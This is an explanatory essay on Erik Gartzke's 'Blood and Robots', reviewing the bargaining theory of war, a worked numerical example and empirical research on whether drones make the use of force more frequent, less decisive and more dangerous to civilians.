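# Gartzke's "Blood and Robots": does replacing soldiers with machines make force more usable?

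## What Gartzke argues and the theory of war behind it

In *Blood and robots* (2019), Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, asks what happens to war when machines replace soldiers. His main example is the remotely piloted vehicle, or drone, such as the American Predator or Reaper, which lets one side kill while its own personnel stay out of reach. Gartzke concludes that conflict will become more frequent but settle less, that ground forces will gain most from automation, and that civilians will become more tempting targets.

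Gartzke presented drafts at a British defence symposium in Portsmouth in May 2014 and in Singapore that July. The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published the essay online in October 2019 and in a regular issue in 2021. Sechser, Narang and Talmadge (2022) reprinted it as chapter 4 of their edited book, *Emerging Technologies and International Stability* (Routledge). In his Singapore abstract, Gartzke had already stated the conclusions about frequency and civilians, but he did not mention ground forces. He also predicted there that war would become "less informative", which he changed to "less definitive" in the published abstract. The older wording is relevant because much of the argument depends on what two sides learn about each other by fighting.

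"Blood and Robots" is a theoretical essay with no formal model or dataset. Data on its central case could hardly have existed because, as Gartzke notes, war without human combatants had never occurred. He reasons from existing theories of war and production, and takes his examples from the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, the Gulf War of 1991 and an episode of *Star Trek*. His conclusions therefore depend on whether his premises and reasoning are sound.

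Readers often sum up the essay by saying that robots make force more "usable". Force is usable, in this sense, if a leader can order it without losing more lives and political support than the issue at stake justifies. Gartzke writes mostly about casualties, but he adds that technology may free one or both sides from having to mobilise political support before they act.

### The bargaining theory of war

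War destroys lives and property, and it usually ends in a settlement. If the two sides had agreed on that settlement beforehand, both could have kept what the fighting destroyed. The bargaining theory of war therefore explains war by whatever stops the two sides from reaching that agreement in advance. Gartzke takes his version of the theory from Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995).

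Fearon illustrates the idea with two parties who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each party (half of $100, less $20). Neither should accept less than $30 in the bargaining, but any split that gives each of them more than $30, such as $50 and $50 or $65 and $35, is better for both than war.

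Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If neither state likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a peaceful bargain exists as long as fighting costs anything.

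On this account, strength alone does not explain war, because a stronger state can get the larger share it expects without fighting. The costs of war are relative to the stakes, so a state that cares little about an issue has a high *c* even if it expects little damage.

Fearon models each state as a single decision-maker who bears the losses from its decisions. He deliberately sets aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Gartzke's remark about not having to mobilise political support concerns such cases, so it adds to the bargaining theory rather than following from it.

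If a better bargain nearly always exists, why do states sometimes miss it? Fearon gives three possible reasons.

One reason is that the stakes may be indivisible. Gartzke illustrates this with King Solomon's offer to cut a disputed baby in two, which would have left both claimants with less than half of what they wanted. Fearon's example is the dispute over the Spanish throne behind the Franco-Prussian War. No one would have proposed that two princes reign in alternate years. Fearon finds this reason the least compelling, since states can usually pay compensation or bring other issues into the deal. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are a case of the next problem, promises that the other side cannot trust.

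No court enforces agreements between states, so a state that is growing stronger may accept today's terms and demand better ones in ten years. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight now, while its chances are still good. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly.

The remaining reason is private information combined with a motive to bluff. A government knows things about its own forces and willingness to suffer that its opponents do not. Suppose each side in the $100 example is certain it will win. War then looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 gives both sides $80. Talking may not help, because a weak or half-hearted state gains by making the same claims as a strong and determined one.

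Fearon describes how this worked before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese troops, and revealing Japan's war plan would have helped Russia counter it. A signal generally has to involve some sacrifice to be believable, as mobilising troops and fighting do.

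*Blood and robots* reviews all three explanations but relies mainly on the last one, about information, which Gartzke had favored for twenty years. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) compared war to poker: if every player knew every hand, those with bad cards would not bet and those with good cards would win almost nothing. He also argued that commitment problems mostly come down to uncertainty about the future, and that the exceptions lead to rare and very destructive wars. Readers who think most wars come from shifts in power will probably find the conclusions of *Blood and robots* less secure.

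### What the two sides are uncertain about

Uncertainty before a war is about both capability, which is what a side can do in a fight, and resolve, which is how much loss it will accept to get its way. A side often has much of one and little of the other. Insurgents defending their homeland may have few weapons but great resolve, while a distant power fighting them may be well armed but have little resolve.

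Gartzke also separates two ways of using violence. In conquest, a side takes what it wants directly. In coercion, it hurts or threatens an opponent until the opponent gives way. In his example, a mugger who demands money is using coercion, even if he injures the victim, as long as the victim decides whether to hand it over. If the mugger knocks the victim unconscious and goes through his pockets, he is using conquest.

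A state can take land and goods by conquest, but it can change another state's policy only by coercion, because the change needs at least nominal consent. Gartzke thinks that modern governments have moved from conquest towards coercion, largely because rich states would rather buy what they need than seize and hold territory. If he is right, many of the disputes in which a rich state might send machines end only when the other side agrees to end them.

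### Security as a product

The second part of the argument comes from economics. Gartzke treats armies as producers of security, which they make from labour and capital as a factory makes goods. Tanks can replace soldiers, but only up to a point, because each works better with some of the other. The best mix depends on technology and prices. Where labour is scarce and people place a high value on lives, an army has good reason to buy machines.

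Armies have long replaced some soldiers with machines such as artillery, armour and aircraft. But combat requires an enormous number of judgements that machines could not make, so people still had to be present. In Gartzke's account, this need for soldiers discouraged powerful states from some interventions abroad and gave weaker opponents a reason to resist on the battlefield, where they could still inflict casualties.

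Remote control lets a drone pilot make decisions at a screen far from the fighting. In the past, anyone who wanted to inflict harm in war had to risk suffering it, and drones begin to remove that risk for the side that has them. An autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, would go further and replace some of the pilot's judgement. Gartzke uses the terms "robots" and "automation" loosely, but most of his argument requires only that people fight from a distance.

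Lindsay, a frequent co-author of Gartzke's, argues in *The More Dismal Science* (2024) that military AI makes people more important, because cheaper machine prediction raises the value of human judgement. This seems compatible with Gartzke's argument, since judgement can matter more even when the people exercising it are further from the fighting. Lindsay adds that the war in Ukraine has shown how two sides can use drones in a long and painful contest of attrition. This is more of a problem for Gartzke, because it suggests that cheaper warfare may still be very expensive, and that the savings from automation could disappear once both sides have the machines.

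### The argument step by step

Gartzke does not number his premises, but they run roughly as follows.

1. War costs both sides something, so most disputes end in a bargain. States fight mainly when they disagree about who would win, or about who would bear more.
2. Fighting helps to settle a dispute because it shows each side what the other can do and how much it will suffer to get its way.
3. Technologically advanced societies value their soldiers' lives highly and replace soldiers with machines where they can. Until now, the need for human judgement kept some people in the line of fire.
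4. Remote control removes that need, so a side can inflict harm without exposing its own people.
5. Losing machines hurts less than losing people. A side that risks only machines pays less to fight, and also shows less resolve.
6. An opponent who cannot beat the machines and will not concede has to look for something whose loss does hurt.
7. Occupying territory takes a great deal of labour, which helped to make conquest unattractive in the later twentieth century.

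The abstract's conclusions follow from these premises. Conflict becomes more frequent because states lose less by using force, and less definitive because fighting with small losses leaves both sides still unsure of each other's resolve. Ground forces gain because machines could take over the patrolling and routine work that make occupation so expensive. Inhibitions against targeting civilians weaken because, once soldiers have left the battlefield, civilians are the people an enemy can still reach.

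Gartzke supports some of these conclusions more fully than others. He discusses civilians throughout the essay, but his case for ground forces rests largely on a few paragraphs about occupation near the end. He says that conflict will become more frequent "to the degree that" replacing people with machines lowers the cost of fighting, and he leaves open how much it will.

### What the popular version leaves out

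The popular version of this argument, that robots make war easier, is older than Gartzke's essay. P. W. Singer (2009), in *Wired for War*, reported that some of the first soldiers to work with robots worried that remote war would come to seem "too easy, too tempting". Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, described an "emerging consensus" among scholars that drones increase the initiation of conflict, meaning the first use of force in a dispute.

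The other half of Gartzke's first conclusion is that the additional fighting settles less. If force became easier to use and still settled disputes, a state might use it more often but would at least finish each quarrel. Gartzke instead expects quarrels to continue, with rivals using small amounts of force more or less continuously while stopping short of open war, a pattern that strategists call grey-zone conflict. Occasionally, a skirmish would grow into something larger.

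If everyone can see that the side with the machines will win, the bargaining theory implies that the weaker side should concede without a fight. Gartzke accepts this. He writes at one point in the essay that automation should "relocate contests" rather than primarily affect how often they happen, which fits poorly with the abstract. SMA's *Blood and Robots* (2020), a summary of a talk he gave to a US defence audience, makes the same point, that there is no contest when everyone knows how it will go.

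The two claims may both be true. In his lecture slides *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke (2020) expects that no one will challenge a technological power where its resolve is clear, and that such a power will intervene more in places that matter little to it. Fighting would then decrease over some issues and increase over others. Whether the total rises depends on how many weaker opponents resist rather than give in. For one-sided automated war, in which machines face human fighters, Gartzke calls the net effect "uncertain".

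## Does lower risk to soldiers make force more frequent?

In the bargaining theory, a fall in the cost of war does not by itself cause war. If machines cut one side's cost from $20 to $5 in Fearon's $100 example, the bargaining range for that side's share shrinks from $30–$70 to $45–$70. That side can hold out for better terms, but both sides still prefer any deal within this range to war, and if they know all this they should agree on one.

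Walsh and Schulzke (2018) argue in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that drones may encourage wars by narrowing the range of bargains that both sides prefer to fighting. They reason that nuclear weapons widened this range and may have prevented wars. But a narrower range makes war more likely only if something also keeps the two sides from finding a bargain within it. Gartzke thinks this obstacle is mostly what each side doesn't know about the other.

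### A worked example

Gartzke gives no numbers, so the following illustration is not his. The stakes are still 100, and each state is still equally likely to win. State A makes one demand, and if state B refuses it, they fight. A knows only that a war would cost B between 0 and 40, with every value in that range equally likely.

An even chance of winning is worth 50, so A will demand 50 plus some extra amount, *d*. B prefers war if fighting would cost it less than *d*, and the chance of that is *d*/40. Raising the demand by 1 earns A one more unit if B accepts, which happens with probability (40 − *d*)/40. It also adds 1/40 to the chance of war, and war leaves A worse off than a deal by *d* plus A's own cost. A should raise its demand until the gain and the loss balance:

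40 − *d* = *d* + A's cost

A's best demand is therefore 50 + (40 − A's cost)/2, and the chance of war is (1 − A's cost/40)/2.

If fighting costs A 20, A demands 60 and runs a 25% risk of war. If that cost falls to 5, A demands 67.5 and the risk rises to about 44%. A asks for more because a refusal would hurt it less, not because it wants war more, and B is more likely to resist the larger demand.

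Now suppose B acquires machines too, and its range of possible costs also falls to a quarter, from 0–40 to 0–10. A demands only 52.5, and the chance of war returns to 25%. That chance depends on A's cost relative to the most that B might suffer.

The minimum value of a prize over which A can credibly threaten war does not return to its old level. The threat is credible only if an even chance at the prize is worth more than the war would cost, so the prize must be worth more than 40 if the war costs 20, but only more than 10 if it costs 5.

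| | A's cost | B's possible cost | A's best demand | Chance of war | Smallest stakes for a credible threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 20 | 0–40 | 60 | 25% | 40 |
| Only A has machines | 5 | 0–40 | 67.5 | 44% | 10 |
| Both have machines | 5 | 0–10 | 52.5 | 25% | 10 |

One-sided automation makes each dispute more dangerous, and any automation makes more issues worth a threat. For example, A had no credible threat over something worth 20 before automation. If only A has machines, it will demand the whole 20, and B will fight one time in four.

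The example assumes that A's ignorance stays fixed, which may underestimate drones, since many are built to gather information. Lin-Greenberg describes a school of thought in which drones stabilize a crisis by revealing an opponent's military preparations. That would help A judge B's capability, but A would learn less about how much B is willing to suffer, which is the unknown that matters here.

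### Do casualties restrain leaders?

Cutting A's cost from 20 to 5 assumes that soldiers' deaths make up most of a leader's cost of war. Gartzke's example is Somalia, where President Clinton withdrew American troops after the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid's forces killed 18 Americans. That is one case, and it concerns leaving a conflict rather than entering one.

Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, compared George W. Bush's and Barack Obama's attitudes to risk during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. They estimated these attitudes by coding the verbs in the presidents' statements, and asked how the attitudes affected the choice between crewed and uncrewed weapons. Bush's calculations changed with the situation, while Obama's stayed constant.

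In a later article, *How Will Trump Wage War?*, Macdonald and Schneider say more plainly that Obama was averse to risk and relied heavily on drones, while Bush was readier to send crews. They count around 50 drone strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan under Bush and more than 500 under Obama. They also attribute some of the increase to better and more plentiful drones and to continued public support for the programme.

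This is decent evidence that the safety of pilots affects which weapon a president picks, but much weaker evidence that drones lead to additional uses of force. If Obama would otherwise have sent crewed jets, the drones only replaced those attacks. They increased the number of attacks only where he would otherwise have held back, and comparing two presidents cannot separate those cases.

According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2018), officials in Obama's administration feared that drones would lower the threshold for attacks, so they required senior policymakers to oversee their use. CNAS adds that drone operations attract less scrutiny from Congress and the public, partly because they put no American forces at risk and partly because many are secret. This fits Gartzke's suggestion that leaders with machines can skip some of the work of winning political support. But because many drone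 operations are both secret and safe for American forces, it is hard to tell which feature reduces scrutiny more.

### Do casualties restrain the public?

The best-controlled evidence concerns voters. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market and gave each an invented news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories varied the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose (fighting terrorists, restraining a hostile government, stopping mass killings or protecting a government from its internal opponents). Roughly 300 people read each of the twelve versions.

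Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops, so the stories worked as intended. Readers supported drone attacks more than ground attacks for all four purposes. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the purpose was to stop mass killings.

But the differences were small. The drone effect was about as large as the gap between men and women, and no larger than the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public but would rarely make an unpopular war popular. They add that the public does not decide whether to go to war, and a determined leader may ignore a shift of this size.

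McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that experiments of this kind may overstate even this modest effect, because the choice of weapon depends on the conflict. Someone who reads that the government plans to use drones may picture a different sort of mission, and may approve because of the mission rather than because pilots are safer.

Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver (2006) offer a rival account of what the public cares about in *Success Matters*. They found that Americans' tolerance for military deaths in the Iraq war depended on whether people thought the war was right and whether they thought it would succeed. Expected success mattered most. They also note that mounting casualties did not always reduce support.

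Walsh and Schulzke also review 2014 polls about the Islamic State, which show a similar pattern. More Americans favoured a combination of drones and piloted aircraft than favoured drones and cruise missiles alone, although the combination put pilots at risk. Sending military advisers to Iraq was almost as popular as air strikes. A likely reason is that people thought the riskier options would work better.

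If Reifler and colleagues are right, removing soldiers from danger gives leaders less freedom to use force than Gartzke supposes. A drone campaign that seems to be failing should lose public support even if no American dies in it, and a successful war can keep that support despite many deaths. But their evidence comes from a large war already under way, in which the government had staked a great deal. Casualties may matter more in the small, optional interventions that Gartzke has in mind, where a leader would struggle to justify any deaths.

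Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, tested how drones affect the initial decision to use force. He ran survey experiments with members of the public and military personnel, conducted wargames, and studied American reconnaissance in the Cold War and Israel's use of drones since the 1960s. He concludes that drones lead states to launch military operations more often during crises, chiefly because drones remove the risk of casualties and the political trouble that follows. Of all this research, his comes closest to testing Gartzke's claim directly, and it supports the direction of the claim, though the experiments measure what people say they would approve or order in an imagined crisis.

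### What the spread of drones can show

Drones have spread. In his 2022 article, Lin-Greenberg wrote that over 80 countries operated aerial drones. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an MIT News article about his 2025 book, puts the number of countries with access to military drones at about 100. The two figures measure slightly different things, and a country with access to drones may not have used them in combat. Armed groups also have drones. Hezbollah has flown them against Israel and in the Syrian civil war.

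None of this shows that drones cause conflict. A government that expects a war has a reason to buy drones, so the threat of war may explain the purchases. Drones have also become cheaper and better, so they would have spread even in a peaceful decade. Where they replace crewed aircraft, drone missions can rise while the total use of force stays the same.

A better test would compare similar countries with and without drones. In her Duke University master's thesis, *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, Hung (2024) attempted this for militarily weak states between 2000 and 2020. She examined pairs of countries year by year to test whether drones made a crisis between them more or less likely. In theory, drones might either deter a stronger neighbour or embolden their owner.

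Hung found that having drones had no statistically significant effect on how often crises occurred. In her simplest model, which covers 3,182 observations, crises occurred in about 3.8% of cases without drones, and the rate was about 0.7 percentage points higher for each side that had them. The margin of error allows for anything from a fall of about a sixth to a rise of about a half, so the result hardly counts against Gartzke.

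The measure of possession is a bigger problem. Because few records show when states acquired drones, Hung dated possession from a state's first use of them in a conflict. A country that bought drones and deterred its enemies without using them would count as having none. Her two case studies also point to opposite effects. Azerbaijan used drones in its 2020 offensive against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, while Ukraine used them to inflict much heavier losses on invading Russian forces. Hung suggests that the two effects may cancel out in the average.

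### Initiation and escalation

A state may use force more readily and still be less likely to end up in a large war, depending on whether its uses of force escalate. Lin-Greenberg's wargames are the most informative evidence on escalation.

He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, which acted as American planning staffs. In the scenario, a hostile state shoots down an American reconnaissance plane over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

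All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft proposed military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. Some of their members joked about the loss, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But several worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft.

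Seven teams is a small sample, but their recommendations split completely by type of aircraft. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the teams would have recommended strikes in any case, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed version one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg does not make this calculation, and he treats the games mainly as a way to learn how people reason.

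As a check, he gave 158 American officers a similar scenario in a survey. They chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This held even when the pilot was rescued or captured rather than killed, so deaths cannot be the whole explanation.

In both the wargames and the survey, the participants were Americans with military backgrounds rather than elected leaders, nothing real was at stake, and no opposing team could respond to their moves. The strongest option in the survey was a single limited strike. More importantly for Gartzke's argument, Lin-Greenberg tested how a state reacts when it loses a machine, which was unarmed in the wargames, but not how it reacts when an enemy's machine kills its people. Gartzke writes mostly about machines that kill,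 and in one-sided automated war the victims are still human.

Two incidents in 2015 fit the pattern. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with air defences to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. The comparison is imperfect, since Russia may have been angrier about the jet because it was the second aircraft Turkey had shot down. Still, the denial matters, because a government can disown a drone far more easily than a dead or captured pilot.

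Whether people were killed seems to affect a state's response more than the price of the equipment lost. When Iran shot down a $130 million American naval drone in 2019, President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone," and the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than an airstrike. After North Korea shot down a crewed American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised forces on a large scale.

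In his 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones widen the range of situations in which leaders will use force, but that the resulting confrontations often do not escalate. He warns of a "moral hazard" in which leaders who think of drones as cheap may get into more confrontations, and he does not claim that drones prevent war.

The other side may also shoot more readily. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to attack a drone if they expect no serious retaliation. Events in Europe in 2025 followed this pattern. NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the Russian drones that entered their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace in September, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

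This makes Lin-Greenberg's findings easier to reconcile with Gartzke's warning that skirmishes may escalate. Gartzke compares the future he expects to Cold War brinkmanship at a much lower intensity, with rivals repeatedly risking a wider conflict and one side usually, but not always, backing down. He worries about the danger that builds up over many incidents, while Lin-Greenberg measures the danger in each one. If drones doubled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each would escalate, the number of serious conflicts would stay the same. Nobody knows either figure well enough to say which effect is larger. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that a state that keeps losing drones may eventually respond more forcefully, especially if it has few to spare.

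### More force, or force in different places?

Gartzke says automation should "relocate contests", which makes it even harder to judge whether force becomes more frequent. He is referring to weaker opponents who cannot beat the machines and will not attack civilians. Where they concede, peace follows, but the stronger side starts to use force in places it used to consider marginal.

A small change to the worked example produces the same result. Suppose A's machines are so effective that everyone knows a war would cost B at least 20, though it might still cost as much as 40. With its own cost at 5, A now does best to demand 70. B always accepts, so the chance of war falls from 44% to zero. A can still threaten war over things worth as little as 10, which it would previously have left alone. Whether one-sided automation makes a dispute more dangerous therefore depends on how it changes A's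 uncertainty about B's cost of war, as well as on how much it lowers A's own.

American drone strikes in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan do not show whether lower risk to soldiers makes force more frequent overall. The United States used force in places where it might not have risked many soldiers, but a count of strikes leaves out disputes that ended because one side gave in. Gartzke thinks this happened after the 1991 Gulf War, when less determined governments conceded issues that might have brought them into conflict with the United States. To measure the net effect, researchers would need a record of demands and concessions as well as attacks, and an estimate of how many crewed missions the drones replaced.

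## Why cheap fighting settles less and endangers civilians

In the bargaining theory of war, two sides can stop fighting once they have learned from the fighting how the rest of the war would go. Gartzke argues that a side fighting with machines still shows what it can do, but reveals far less about how much it is willing to suffer to get its way.

In the previous section's example, state A without machines would fight only over a prize worth more than 40 to it, so an opponent who saw A fight would learn that A valued the prize at more than 40. With machines, the opponent learns only that A values it at more than 10. A might care a great deal or very little, so the opponent has a reason to hold out.

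Gartzke adds that sending machines may suggest weak resolve, since a state may have joined the fight only because it had little to lose. The weaker side knows it would lose a decisive battle, so it avoids one and tries to outlast its enemy. Each side then has to judge the other's resolve largely by how long it keeps fighting, and the war lasts longer.

### Simulated war and robot war

Gartzke illustrates the problem with a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* about two planets that fight by computer. The computer simulates attacks and works out who would have died. Those citizens then report to "disintegration booths" to be killed, while the buildings stay intact. Such a war could settle a dispute about resolve, because eventually one side would find the deaths unbearable, but it would reveal nothing about what either side's forces could do.

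Gartzke doubts that the arrangement could last. Each planet would gain by cheating, and the two would first have to agree on how the computer should model the war. If they could do that, they would already agree on who would win and with what losses, and they could settle without killing anyone.

Robot armies reverse the example by fighting real battles in which nobody has to die. Both sides find out whose forces are better. Losing machines also reveals some resolve, because machines cost money. But a state buys them partly to make its losses easier to bear, and an opponent can estimate their price fairly well. Two sides that know what the machines are worth can allow for the losses when they bargain. If they fight anyway, Gartzke reasons, they probably disagree about something else, such as how much the prize matters or how many lives each would give for it.

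### After one robot army wins

If two countries send robot armies against each other and one army destroys the other, the losing country may accept defeat, especially if the issue is minor. But it still has its population, its government and probably its factories, so it can refuse the winner's terms, build more robots or look for allies. It may also guess that a country that fights with machines is sensitive to casualties, and attack that country's people.

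The winner can offer generous terms or look for other targets. Factories are the obvious choice, because destroying them keeps the loser from rearming. If robots also staff the factories, attacking them may kill few people, but the loser can still refuse the winner's terms. Gartzke expects the winner to then consider killing people, because nothing else it can destroy matters enough to change the loser's mind.

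This reasoning works for coercion, where the loser has to consent, but much less well for conquest. A country with no army left may be unable to stop the winner's machines from taking the disputed territory or even its capital. Gartzke limits the claim to wars with limited aims, where the winner doesn't want to occupy the loser. But he also predicts that ground robots will make occupation easier. If he is right, winners will need the loser's consent less often, and some robot wars will be quite decisive.

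He also acknowledges that robot armies might become too valuable to risk. Britain and Germany kept their fleets in port for most of the First World War because losing them would have endangered too much else. States with such armies might send soldiers instead, or avoid war.

### Can cheap force be credible?

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks that a threat can be more believable when the state making it risks little by carrying it out. In long and inconclusive wars, she argues, a state shows resolve more by continuing to fight than by starting, and it can keep drones flying for years. If the state suffers hardly any losses, its opponent has less reason to hope that it will tire of them. Zegart also thinks that near-certain, precise punishment may affect an opponent's psychology.

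Her evidence includes surveys of 259 foreign military officers who attended the US National Defense University and Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. The officers found costly signals less convincing than the theory assumes. As experienced professionals, they were better subjects than students, but they were judging threats in a survey rather than deciding whether to give in to one. Insurgents defending their homes might answer differently.

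Sterbenz and Trager (2019) give a more conditional answer in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*. In their account, a signal of resolve has to involve enough sacrifice or risk to deter a bluffing state from sending it. When a state would lose little by going to war, it can easily carry out its threat, so it needs to do less to prove that it will. Against a much weaker opponent, moving drones to the border may be enough, where previously the state might have needed a tripwire force, a small contingent of soldiers whose deaths in an attack would draw their country into the war.

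Sterbenz and Trager expect that signals which put little at risk will fail against an opponent who can do great harm in return. Sending drones towards a nuclear power does not show a willingness to suffer a nuclear attack. They think putting soldiers at risk will become an even stronger signal in such confrontations.

Sterbenz and Trager also see a problem for the stronger side in lopsided disputes, because a diplomatic demand is more believable when making it carries some risk, and a very powerful state risks little. They expect such states to rely more on a reputation for carrying out threats, which makes backing down more damaging for both sides and can lead to wars that neither wanted. They disagree with Gartzke about whether low-risk threats can be credible, but like him they expect more conflict.

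Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the weaker side can do. Zegart assumes it has no armed drones. Sterbenz and Trager's case for cheap signals assumes it has neither armed drones nor any other way to do substantial damage to the stronger side's society. Gartzke assumes it can find people to hurt. In the worked example, A can credibly promise to keep bearing losses of 5, but the opponent still doesn't know whether A would bear losses of 25 once bombs started going off in A's cities.

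Zegart's assumption has become less safe since her survey. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) cites conflict data to report that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018. The number of armed groups and other non-state actors that launched a drone attack rose from six to 91.

### Do drones make wars longer?

Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones prolong civil wars in two main ways. Drones make it hard to advance, because defenders can see an attack coming and strike exposed soldiers cheaply. They also make it easier for foreign governments to help one side, by supplying or flying drones, and civil wars with foreign intervention tend to last longer.

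Schwartz and colleagues use Sudan as an example of both effects. At the start of the war, only the army had an air force. The United Arab Emirates then supplied Chinese-made drones to the army's rival, the Rapid Support Forces, while Iran and Egypt sent drones to the army. Schwartz and colleagues think this made the war more even and more deadly. They also suggest that cheap drones made Ethiopia's government less willing to negotiate.

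They accept that drones can also speed up a victory. Azerbaijan used them to destroy about $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwandan drone strikes helped the M23 rebels capture Goma, the largest city in the east. In both places, one side had a large advantage in drones or its opponent lacked a good defence against them.

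This argument relies on examples and doesn't systematically compare wars with drones to similar wars without them. Sudan's war might have been long even without drones. Even if the conclusion about duration is correct, the examples are weak evidence for Gartzke's explanation. A battlefield stalemate has little to do with whether machines hide a side's resolve. Foreign support is closer to his argument, because governments intervene more readily when their own soldiers are safe, but it prolongs a war mainly by keeping both sides armed.

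Schwartz and colleagues also cite the war between Russia and Ukraine, although it is not a civil war. Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month and expected to produce up to 4 million in 2025. Drones and foreign help allowed it to hold off a country with many more soldiers, so the war is good evidence that drones can contribute to a stalemate.

The war in Ukraine can't test what happens when machines replace soldiers, because soldiers on both sides have continued to die in very large numbers. If anything, it raises a doubt about Gartzke's claim that human losses help settle disputes by demonstrating resolve. Both countries showed great resolve and suffered appalling losses, yet the first three years of full-scale war did not produce a settlement. Heavy losses may not settle a dispute quickly or reliably, particularly if each side doubts that the other would keep a bargain.

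### Why the weaker side might attack civilians

Gartzke thinks that if the stronger side has removed its soldiers from the battlefield, the weaker side must concede or find other people to attack. Destroying robots achieves little because the stronger side can replace them. The remaining targets are political leaders, supply networks, allies and the general population.

An opponent may also expect such attacks to work. A state that sends machines shows that it values its soldiers' lives, and it may not care much about the dispute. Gartzke infers that fairly modest harm to its people could persuade it to withdraw.

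The choice is rarely so stark, because people still have to pilot drones, maintain them and guard their bases, and an enemy that can reach those people has military targets. Gartzke acknowledges that they will remain attractive targets, but remote work makes them harder to find. An enemy can also hide, wait or get drones of its own. Soldiers' presence does not protect civilians either. Russia has repeatedly struck Ukrainian cities and power stations while Ukrainian soldiers were well within its reach.

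### Drone strikes and militant attacks in Pakistan

The closest thing to a test is the American drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas, near the Afghan border. Most of the militant groups there had little ability to attack the United States. According to Walsh's *Is Technology the Answer?* (2018), strikes rose from 36 in 2008 to 122 in 2010, so researchers have a good deal of variation to study.

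Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that drone strikes that killed militants increased terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism. Gartzke and Walsh argue that drones drove militants out of the countryside and into cities, where the terrain was unfamiliar and the state was stronger, so the militants turned to easier targets.

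Pakistan's government shared intelligence for the strikes, and Walsh suggests that militants who could not coerce Washington may also have been trying to coerce Islamabad into ending its help. This fits Gartzke's prediction that a weaker side will attack the allies of a power it can't reach.

Other researchers found that the strikes reduced violence. In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) compared the seven districts of the tribal areas week by week from January 2007 to September 2011, which gave them 1,729 observations. They allowed for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected the whole region in a given week. Districts averaged about 0.88 terrorist attacks a week, but 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. Johnston and Sarbahi found no sign that militants had moved their attacks to nearby areas, and they could not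 conclude that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike.

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, estimate a larger effect. They associate the drone programme with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, which had about 21 a month the year before. They attribute much of the fall to fear of drones, which made militants travel, communicate and trust each other less. In CISAC's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir concludes that the campaign weakened al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban, though it also harmed civilians.

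These findings are compatible with Gartzke and Walsh's if violence fell where the drones flew and rose in distant cities. Johnston and Sarbahi's displacement result concerns areas near the strikes, while Karachi, for example, is hundreds of kilometres away.

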